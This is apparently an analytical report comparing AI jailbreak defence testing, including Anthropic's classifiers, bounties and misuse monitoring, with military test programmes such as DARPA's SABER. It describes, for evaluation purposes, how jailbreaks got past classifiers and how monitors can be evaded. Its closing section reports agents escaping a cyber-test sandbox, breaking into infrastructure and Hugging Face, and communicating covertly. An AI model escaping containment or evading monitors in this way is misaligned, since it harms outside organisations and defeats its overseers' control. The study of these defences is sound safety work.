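### A version fit to deploy

The researchers redesigned the filters by training them from a smaller model, greatly expanding the list of harmless topics and resetting the thresholds. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude alone and 4.4 per cent with the filters on.

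The filters increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. But these filters covered only chemical weapons. A version built the same way for the prototype's broader list wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic, according to Sharma and colleagues.

In the January 2025 study, people attacked a version of the classifiers that was impractical to deploy. The deployable version was checked only with automated tests and replays of earlier attacks.

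### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a version of Claude protected by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got Claude to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The successful methods included disguised text, role-play and prompt injection. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

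The challenge doesn't prove that the deployable filters were weaker than the prototype. Suppose participants find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is then

e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 28 per cent.

The bounty could therefore have ended without a winner even if the prototype had been no stronger. The questions and participants also differed, which further weakens the comparison.

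### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found more weaknesses in the old design, which used one filter to read the request and another to read the answer. An attacker could hide the connection between the two. Their replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50 per cent more computing, so the researchers added a first stage that needs little computing and passes only suspicious conversations to the main classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal calculations. It passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic.

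Red-teamers attacked four systems in turn. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack method a high-risk vulnerability if it gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that answered all eight questions | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
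|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but the numbers are small. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities. The chance of finding one or none would be

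e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12 per cent.

The final version is therefore probably stronger than the old design, though these counts aren't conclusive. They provide almost no evidence that it is stronger than the two versions in between.

The reduction in computing is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1 per cent, down from 23.7 per cent. It also reports an 87 per cent drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The drop is only about 32 per cent when compared with the rebuilt old design in the table, and both intermediate versions refused less traffic than the final one.

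People outside these programmes have had more success. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the same attack got 92 to 100 per cent of 25 harmful biology requests past the latest deployed classifier on three Claude models, which lost less than 5 per cent of their ability when jailbroken.

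The last finding matters because jailbreaks often make a model less capable. One earlier attack had cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 49 per cent, and another had cut it to 32 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers could probably find methods that reduced capability less, and attackers later did.

### What the developers already knew

To help avoid overfitting, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attacks, some of them entirely new, built with methods and rewordings that they had not used to vary the training examples. The filters blocked over 95 per cent of these attacks.

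The researchers did not train the classifiers on these attacks, but the developers could see them, and some of the material for the wider set of attacks came from Anthropic's testing of earlier prototypes. The researchers also chose the two thresholds that worked best on that wider set. This probably improved the result only slightly, because adjusting two thresholds can't tailor a filter to thousands of attacks. Still, the Pentagon's manual on AI-enabled systems requires an independent test set that developers never see, so this one would not qualify.

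In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran a better check by testing their probes on about 7,000 conversations from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The red-teamers had written their attacks for other systems, so the test replayed existing attacks. The researchers also used the test data to choose how much weight to give each filter, though equal weights worked almost as well.

New attackers who could adapt their methods provide stronger evidence, and they beat one version after another. These defeats resemble those of the Go program KataGo, but they don't prove overfitting, because an imperfect filter will eventually fail if people keep trying, even if it handles old and new attacks equally well. An overfitted filter would do worse on new attacks than on old ones. Sharma and colleagues found such a gap in their input classifiers, and it was smaller when they built the classifier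 from a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting and recommend regular human red-teaming.

In June 2026, Anthropic trained another classifier for its new model, Claude Fable 5, after Amazon researchers found a way round the existing cybersecurity classifiers. The new classifier stopped their technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The technique was already known by then, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a variation. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

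### One method for every question

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it worries most about people without expertise. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In a simple model, they assume the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If he needs ten answers and the chances are independent, he has only a 0.6 per cent chance of getting them all (0.6^10).

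The 60 per cent comes from the bounty's most successful participant, whose reports together answered six of the ten questions in full detail. It is the share of questions answered, not the success rate of individual attempts. An attacker who needs only those six answers already has a method for getting each one. A trained chemist stuck on one step may need only a single answer, and a search for universal jailbreaks was not designed to measure that risk.

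Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, made a similar objection during the public challenge. He was disappointed by the goal of a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and had classed the jailbreak that alarmed the American government as "narrow".

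The measure also depends heavily on the hardest question. In the first bounty, only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. An organiser could reduce the number of universal jailbreaks to zero by adding one very hard question, without improving the filters. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of their eight questions before testing the last two systems, so the zeros in the table may partly reflect harder questions.

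Anthropic has since proposed a broader scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others can find the method. Unlike a count of answered questions, it would distinguish a jailbreak that yields textbook facts from one that gives an expert the missing step.

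### The attackers a bounty attracts

A bounty programme tests a system only against the attackers who take part. Sharma and colleagues concede that their participants represented only some of the possible adversaries, and that people who could collect a reward for half the detail had little reason to look for more powerful attacks. The first programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the public challenge paid about $15 per estimated hour. Some experts will take part for fun or reputation, but those rates are unlikely to attract many who could work for a security company.

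Changes in the rewards can also affect the results. For the last two systems in the table, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 but paid less for methods that answered fewer questions. This encouraged people to look for universal jailbreaks but gave them less reason to report partial ones, which could have lowered the count of high-risk vulnerabilities.

Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Anthropic. In November 2026 it announced Anvil, an automated red team built on Claude. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays the company's results. In one bounty on biology classifiers, people had spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours and found a serious jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Anvil found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biology tests and matched them in the other. The human results alone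 would have made the classifiers look much stronger.

Anthropic replies that the filters don't have to be unbeatable. They make jailbreaks far harder to find, it says, and real attackers would have neither a program to grade their answers nor unlimited time to attack a system that never changed. Staff could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters and then update the classifiers. UK AISI partly supports this. Its attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. The institute also notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers.

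But most of that effort goes into the first success, and UK AISI estimates that running its finished attack costs about $330. Defence therefore depends heavily on detecting the attacker. The attack needed about 660,000 queries, which UK AISI sent from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. It thinks repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

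Anthropic has added one such layer of monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after it replies. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the most urgent ones. It also flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations. Because the benchmark is another classifier, the 78 per cent doesn't account for misuse that both miss. Zhang and colleagues say the system has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

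Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that the system flags conversations without blocking them and may miss people who deliberately evade it. Such monitoring works best against long projects. If its errors were independent, a monitor that catches one harmful conversation in five would miss all 20 conversations in a project about 1 per cent of the time (0.8^20). The errors may not be independent, because a disguise that gets past the monitor once could do so every time. Flagging also doesn't stop an attacker who needs only one answer, since he already has it when the conversation is flagged.

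### From developmental to operational testing

Anthropic's automated tests resemble the military's developmental stage, while the bounties and the public challenge are closer to the military's adversarial tests. Anthropic didn't follow the military's order of testing, because people attacked the prototype before the company had a deployable version. The red team therefore found problems while the design was still easy to change.

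Operational testing also requires typical users, and Anthropic had better access to them than most armed forces do. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it ran the final version in the background on real Claude traffic. The trial measured how many ordinary requests the system would refuse, and did so better than a test with stand-ins could have, but it didn't measure resistance to attack.

Neither the public challenge nor UK AISI's test measured how defenders respond to an attack. Anthropic kept the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, and UK AISI's accounts were exempt from bans. The Pentagon's adversarial tests do measure that response. A comparable test of Claude would let a red team use ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring staff, and count the harmful answers it obtained before anyone stopped it. This is the most important test to add, because Anthropic's defence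 of the classifiers relies on monitoring.

Anthropic wrote the list of forbidden content, set the pass mark and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. The classifiers did not need an outside authority's approval before release. In November 2026, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much safety testing was still done inside the companies that build the models.

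In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, the American government barred foreign nationals from both models. It imposed these export controls after learning of the Amazon report. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The company says that weaker models could do everything described in the report, and that researchers at CAISI considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. A government can evidently take a model off the market, but in this case it acted after release and, as Anthropic points out, without an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify intervention.

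Weapons testers are more independent than AI red-teamers, but no outside body can block an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 either, because the officials who approve fielding work for the department that wants the weapon. The military also lacks a public record like the one Cunningham and colleagues provide, which covers attempts, failures and overhead for four successive versions of the classifiers. The Air Force classified information about which side won the X-62A's dogfights, so outsiders can't tell whether its frequent software changes made the agents harder to beat.

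## DARPA's SABER programme for red-teaming battlefield AI

Pentagon rules require testers to attack the AI in a weapon, but in early 2025 the Pentagon had no team equipped to do so in the field. That March, DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a two-year programme to build one. The red team is to attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone with rotors, outdoors and in conditions close to real use.

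### Why the risks were "largely unknown"

DARPA states on its *SABER* programme page that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Researchers have known since 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output. They have since published thousands of papers on such attacks, but nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), its call for bids from companies, explains the problems with that evidence. Researchers usually start with the model's parameters and direct control of its input, which an enemy would have to obtain. They also tend to test single images, whereas a camera on a moving vehicle records an object from changing distances and angles, in changing light and weather. DARPA therefore treats the published results as an upper bound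 and says nobody knows whether real attacks would reach it.

The gap could be large. Suppose an attack fools a model in 90 per cent of laboratory trials. If an enemy gains the necessary access in half his attempts, and half the attacks he then launches survive the weather and viewing angle, the attack works

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5 per cent

of the time. A laboratory paper reports only the 90 per cent.

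But the laboratory figure is an upper bound only for the attack that researchers tested. An enemy may have a better one, or may attack other parts of the system instead of the model. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and training process around it. The true risk could therefore be higher or lower than the figures in the papers.

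Two years earlier, a National Academies committee that advised the Air Force had reached similar conclusions in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). It found that researchers mostly studied attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model, which ordinary security would probably prevent. It considered the standard test datasets inadequate for simulating operational attacks. It also found that developers had built defences against known attacks that were "not effective for novel attacks". The Go program KataGo and most of the twelve language-model defences had the same problem.

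The National Academies committee acknowledged the danger. An enemy without access to a model can develop an attack on a similar one and hope it also works on the target. The enemy may also have corrupted the training data so that the model misbehaves only when it meets a particular trigger. Testers can't try every possible trigger, so the committee suggested simulating such a failure and checking whether a separate monitor detects it.

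### RAND's test with a Jeep

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND tried to measure the gap between attacks in the laboratory and in the field. They imagined an enemy hiding a valuable vehicle from American surveillance, and concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies.

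Their first experiment was entirely digital. A small image classifier labelled 73 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 8 per cent against an attacker who knew everything about it, and to 18 per cent against one who knew neither its design nor its training data. Secrecy therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, though the pictures were tiny and the classifier was simple.

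For the field experiment, the researchers attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of three detection models. When they added the patterns digitally, detection rates fell almost to zero. The printed versions disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft would take patterns at least the size of football fields.

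They add that even an attack that worked 99 per cent of the time would let the software identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video. That figure is an average, and because neighbouring frames look almost alike, the detections could all come in one short burst, followed by a long period in which the vehicle stayed hidden.

The experiment is good evidence against one use of one kind of attack, but weaker evidence about others. Zhang and colleagues did not study decoys, which are meant to make a system see things that aren't there, and one of their three models often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a pattern. Scale would also be much less of a problem for an enemy attacking a self-driving vehicle, whose cameras pass within metres of objects on the ground.

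Their more general objection, which is harder to answer, is that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective options than an attack designed for AI. If he can break into a network to alter the images, for example, he can also launch more destructive attacks.

SABER's design takes account of the criticism of laboratory research by measuring how feasible attacks are. The red team must get its attacks to work outdoors, and its score depends on how much time and money they take. But SABER leaves out ordinary attacks that don't work through the AI, so its results can't show whether an enemy would choose one of those instead.

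### Earlier programmes

DARPA's previous programme in this area, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, developed defences for machine learning and shared tools for testing them. For SABER, by contrast, DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it wanted to assess vulnerabilities and was "not interested in defense".

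This order makes sense because developers who don't know which attacks work in the field may spend years defending against the wrong ones. The disadvantage is that SABER has no stage in which the owners repair a vehicle and the red team tries a new attack on it, which is how the Go researchers exposed overfitting. The red team will tell the owners what it found, but the programme does not include improving their systems.

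Researchers had red-teamed the AI of an autonomous vehicle before SABER. In 2023 Walter, Barrett and Tam proposed a checklist for red-teaming maritime autonomous systems and used it to find several kinds of vulnerability in a real one. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a slide presentation for bidders, claims that operational AI red-teaming "does not exist", which describes the Pentagon more fairly than the whole field. SABER adds repeated field experiments, a score that includes the attacker's costs, and a deliberate combination of methods.

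### Four methods in one attack

DARPA groups the methods under the acronym PACE:

- Physical methods change the surroundings that the sensors observe.
- Adversarial-AI methods use knowledge of how models learn to find inputs that a model will get wrong.
- Cyber methods break into computers and networks.
- Electronic warfare interferes with sensors and signals.

Specialists usually study these methods separately, but one can supply what another lacks. For instance, an adversarial-AI attack may need information about the model that a cyber attack might be able to steal. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says researchers haven't fully explored "how an adversary can combine these things to cause real harm".

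The red team must cause any damage through the AI, whatever method it uses. It may steal a model's parameters to plan a better deception, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule separates the new risk from older ones that cyber testers already know how to assess, but it also prevents a comparison with cheaper conventional attacks. DARPA could fix this by letting the red team make a few such attacks under the same conditions and scoring them the same way.

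SABER covers only discriminative AI, which interprets data, for example by recognising an obstacle in a camera image. DARPA excluded language models and other generative AI, partly because industry already red-teams them. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI-enabled systems also leaves out generative AI.

Attackers in SABER won't always have the full knowledge that Nasr and colleagues assumed. The announcement says the red team will receive no passwords, planted backdoors or model parameters in advance. But DARPA also told bidders that it would vary the information provided, from white-box access at one extreme to "hidden-box" access at the other. If DARPA reports results separately for each level, they will show how well secrecy protects a real vehicle. RAND could examine this only on a small classifier.

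### Who attacks and who keeps the score

SABER has three technical teams. On the first, several companies develop attack methods and one company combines them into a toolkit. The second, the blue team, provides the vehicle and the drone, which its members already own. The third is a government team drawn from national laboratories, research centres and official experts.

The roles are less separate than the names suggest. The government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the companies' tools, and measures the results. DARPA says the programme's score most directly measures this team's performance.

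The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 wanted the American side's concepts to succeed, and they restricted the opposing force. SABER's organisers have the opposite incentive, because the programme succeeds when the attacks do. They could make the vehicle look more vulnerable than it is by choosing terrain or weather that suits the red team. To guard against this, a separate group could choose the conditions and calculate the score without slowing the work much.

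Bastian's slides present the Pentagon's cyber tests, with their cooperative and adversarial stages, as the model for future tests of AI security. SABER consists of two nine-month exercises.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Self-driving ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Planned location | Seattle area | West Point, New York |
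| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal sensors, satellite positioning, radar and lidar (laser ranging) | Cameras and possibly thermal sensors |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed towards a goal | Share of missions completed |

RAND's researchers argued that combining several types of sensor makes AI harder to deceive. Comparing attacks on the ground vehicle and the drone could help test this, because the ground vehicle has more types of sensor. But the two also move differently and perform different tasks, so a difference in results wouldn't prove that the sensors were responsible. Attacking the same vehicle with some of its sensors switched off would be a better test.

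Each exercise has four experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months, and each experiment lasts at least a week. The red team uses existing tools in the first experiment to set a baseline, then adds the companies' new tools in the other three. It can therefore attack again three times after seeing how the target responded. Few military tests with public plans give an adaptive attacker so many chances.

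But the repetition makes DARPA's main hypothesis harder to test. Bastian wants to know whether a red team with the latest tools can assess battlefield AI more effectively than one without them. By the ninth month, the team will have better tools and eight months' more experience with the same vehicle. If its score rises, either could be the reason. To separate the two, DARPA would need a second team that practised as much but kept the old tools.

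### The formula for red-team effectiveness

DARPA scores the red team with a single number, R:

R = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T is the time needed to create and deliver the attack, and C is the cost. DARPA scales T and C between 0 and 1, where 1 is the maximum time or cost. The three θs are weights that add up to one and reflect how much each factor matters in the operation. A good attack is quick and cheap and leaves the system with little of its performance, so P, T and C are small and R is large.

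Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows the vehicle from 5 metres per second to 2. Then P = 2/5 = 0.4. If T and C are both 0.5, the average of the three factors is 1.4/3, and

R = 3/1.4 ≈ 2.14.

Later the team finds an attack that slows the vehicle to 1.5 metres per second, with T = 0.3 and C = 0.4. P is now 0.3, the factors add up to 1, and R = 3.0. This is a 40 per cent gain, which matches DARPA's target for the final experiment of each exercise. The targets for the second and third experiments are gains of 10 and 20 per cent over the baseline.

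These targets are a little less demanding than they sound. Because R is the inverse of a weighted average, a 40 per cent gain in R requires the average to fall by only 29 per cent (1 − 1/1.4).

For the drone, Bastian's slides and the official announcement define P differently. The slides divide the drone's failure rate under attack by its success rate without one. The announcement uses the same measure in both conditions. Suppose the drone completes 90 per cent of its missions without an attack and 30 per cent under attack. By the announcement's definition,

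P = 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33.

By the slides' definition,

P = 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

The second version doesn't work because a more successful attack could lower the red team's score. If the attack improved until every mission failed, P would rise to 1.11, above the intended maximum of 1, and R would fall. The announcement's definition is the sensible one, and the slides probably contain an error.

### What R hides

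A rise in R doesn't necessarily mean that attacks do more damage. In the first example, the attack slowed the vehicle to 2 metres per second and R was 2.14. If the red team switches to a milder attack that lets the vehicle travel at 3 metres per second, P is 0.6. With T and C cut to 0.2 each, the factors again add up to 1 and R rises to 3.0. This meets the team's final goal, even though the vehicle moves 50 per cent faster than it did under the first attack.

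That may be the right result if an enemy would prefer a cheap attack that works on many vehicles. A commander deciding whether to send this vehicle down a particular road still needs to know P. DARPA says it designed R to bring out a range of trade-offs rather than one best attack, and Bastian's slides plot the three factors separately. Publishing all three would remove much of the problem.

A weak defence can also make a red team look skilled. Suppose a team uses the same attack on two vehicles, with T = C = 0.5 both times. The better-protected vehicle keeps 80 per cent of its speed, which gives R = 1.67. The other keeps 20 per cent, which gives R = 2.5. The team's "effectiveness" is 50 per cent higher against the second vehicle. R depends on both the attack and the target, so testers cannot tell from R alone which was responsible for the result. They could partly separate the two effects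 by having the same team attack a reference vehicle that never changes.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. If the owners improve the vehicle between experiments, R may fall even though the red team has improved too. A careless baseline would instead exaggerate the red team's progress, because a team that tried few of the existing tools in the first month could more easily raise its score by 40 per cent later.

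R also depends on how time and cost are scaled, which DARPA will decide after the baseline experiment in each exercise. If an attack takes ten hours, T is 0.5 when the maximum is 20 hours and 0.25 when it is 40. That change alone would raise R in the first example from 2.14 to 2.61. The weights may also differ between exercises, so a higher R for the drone wouldn't mean that the drone was easier to attack.

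Bastian calls 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, but it moves in the wrong direction. When the red team in the example improved, 1/R fell from 0.47 to 0.33. If 1/R tracked risk, better attacks would have made the vehicle safer. R would be a more natural proxy, though it would have all the faults already described.

Averaging can also obscure rare but severe failures. If an attack has no effect in nine runs out of ten but stops the vehicle completely in the tenth, average speed falls by only 10 per cent and P is 0.9. R has no term for how easily the defenders could notice the attack, so a conspicuous attack and a hidden one with the same P, T and C will receive the same score, even though DARPA plans to experiment with stealth.

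Finally, chance could produce some of the gains DARPA is looking for. Each experiment lasts about a week, which limits the number of missions. Suppose the drone completes 18 of 20 missions without an attack and 6 of 20 under attack. With equal weights and T = C = 0.5, R is 2.25. If the team repeats the 20 attacked missions with an equally effective attack, there is about an 11 per cent chance that the drone will complete three or fewer. R would then be at least 2.57, an increase of 14 per cent, and the team would have passed its first target by luck. DARPA should therefore report the number of runs with every score.

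### Contracts and results in 2026

DARPA originally expected SABER to begin in early November 2025. It then moved the deadline for proposals from 6 May to 3 June, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025). It awarded the first known contracts in February 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records an award of $3,888,370 to the defence company BAE Systems on 1 February. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another award on the same day, for about $4.7 million, without naming the recipient.

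On 4 May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. It is leading the development of physical-world attack methods, together with a specialist in autonomous systems, and will take part in field tests.

No results from SABER appear to be public. DARPA has not announced which month the programme started. If it started in February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027.

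The results may stay secret even after the exercises end. Participants need a Secret clearance or higher, and DARPA must approve anything they want to publish. Like the Air Force with the X-62A, DARPA has good reason to withhold details, because systems of this kind could enter service within three years.

DARPA intends to pass the methods on to other parts of the Pentagon, including U.S. Cyber Command and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Director's office would be the natural place to make such attacks a routine part of weapons testing, but the cuts ordered in May 2025 will leave it with fewer civilian staff.

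## Which lessons carry over in each direction

SABER takes attacks from AI laboratories into military field tests. Researchers, officials and companies have proposed other exchanges between the two fields, mostly with good arguments but little evidence. The obstacles to these exchanges vary because each practice depends on something its field has, such as a law, an empty desert for testing or an easy way to repeat a trial.

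### Independent testers with access to the decision-maker

American operational testers don't work for the office that buys the weapon, and their Director can report bad news directly to the Secretary of Defense. AI developers have moved some way towards independent testing but have no equivalent of that direct access.

The American cybersecurity agency CISA, in *AI Red Teaming*, defines the practice as "third-party safety and security evaluation" and treats it as a subset of ordinary software testing. Much of what companies call red-teaming doesn't meet that definition because it isn't independent. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a team at Microsoft that only looks for weaknesses and leaves the product teams to fix them. This keeps people from judging their own work, but both groups still work for the company that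 wants to sell the product.

Internal testers can struggle to get their organisations to listen. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. It reports that resistance and inertia inside organisations made red-teaming less effective. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, which put them in a weak position to delay a product launch. The researchers recruited some interviewees through others, so the study can't show how common these problems are.

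OpenAI and outside investigators both wrote reports on the company's Hugging Face incident, so the two can be compared directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI's report quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning, unlike the one by METR and Redwood Research. In this case, the independent investigation gave the public information that was missing from the company's own report.

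Access to the decision-maker is harder to copy. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to a model's release, but *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (SecurityWeek, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes a delay of at least six weeks to its training. Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", so the company will judge its own progress. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI would come closer to the Director's position if they had a right to brief the board before each release.

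The Pentagon doesn't consistently apply its own testing approach to language models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges it to go beyond vendor-led pilots and run adversarial tests before deployment.

### Threats drawn from intelligence

Military testers start from what is known about the enemy. The Defense Science Board (2024) wants the Pentagon to assess adversaries' capabilities continuously instead of tying its tests to purchasing decisions. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams adopt a similar practice from cybersecurity, where defenders share reports on real attackers and keep common catalogues of attack methods.

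Such reports would probably lead AI testers to try simple attacks first. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that may have been altered to evade a phishing detector. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. Microsoft's red team also found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better.

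But intelligence about attackers mostly covers what they have already done or prepared, and a new model may make a new kind of crime possible. Microsoft's team connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam by itself. Waiting for reports of such scams would have meant testing for them too late. The team starts from a possible harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it, which doesn't require a known attacker. It also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, because a search for attackers would miss them.

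AI developers can adopt intelligence-led testing for familiar crimes such as fraud. For attacks by foreign states, the best information is often classified, and a company's testers may not have the clearances to see it.

### The whole system and its users

Operational tests examine a complete system operated by typical users, whereas many AI tests examine a model alone. The same model may help with creative writing in one product and summarise patients' records in another, where an error could do far more harm. In one Microsoft operation, the red team combined several weaknesses in an application to extract private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed some of those weaknesses.

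Testing only the model can also make a product look worse than it is. Sinha and colleagues point out that the right controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts, and that safe components can be dangerous in combination.

Tests need to account for users as well as software. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises officers on targets. The chatbot passes its tests, but officers under pressure in the field write urgent-sounding requests. The model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy and misidentifies civilians as targets. Testers might catch this by recreating the stress, but Kwik warns that people may write differently when they know they are in a simulation. Testing with typical users may therefore not be enough unless they are in the same state of mind as they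 would be in the field.

The practice carries over well to a product with a definite job, such as an assistant for hospital staff, but it is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no fixed mission and whose users keep finding new uses for it.

### How a range contains a stray weapon

A weapons test can kill bystanders if the weapon leaves its planned path. Before a flight, safety staff work out where the weapon or its debris could go after a failure, and clear people, ships and aircraft from that area. During the flight, they track the weapon with equipment that doesn't depend on its guidance system. If the weapon crosses a set limit, a safety officer can send a command to shut down its engine or break it up. The officer's job is to protect the public, whatever the test's sponsors prefer.

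The cleared area has to allow for how far a drone travels while staff respond to a fault and after they shut it down. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second and the staff need six seconds to notice a fault, decide and act, during which it covers 300 metres. If they shut it down at a height of 500 metres, it falls for about ten seconds and, ignoring air resistance, travels another 500 metres. The danger area must extend at least 800 metres beyond the limit line.

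Several barriers are better than one, provided they don't share a weakness. If three independent barriers each fail once in 100 tests, all three fail together once in a million. But if one fault, such as a power failure, disables all three once in 10,000 tests, the risk is about 100 times higher. Test ranges therefore try to keep the systems that stop a weapon separate from those that guide it.

### The evaluation incidents of 2026

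In 2026, models got out of cybersecurity tests and reached real organisations. Developers switch off some of a model's safeguards in these tests to learn how well it can break into computers. Weapons testers, by contrast, often make a weapon less dangerous for testing by replacing the warhead with instruments.

In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents were trying to solve a test they had been set. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into both the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

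An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take about 69,000 actions in eight days. The report says agents were already using an internal software-distribution system to communicate in May, and that they compromised the same system in early July and caused an outage. A military range would normally stop testing after an unexplained fault of that size.

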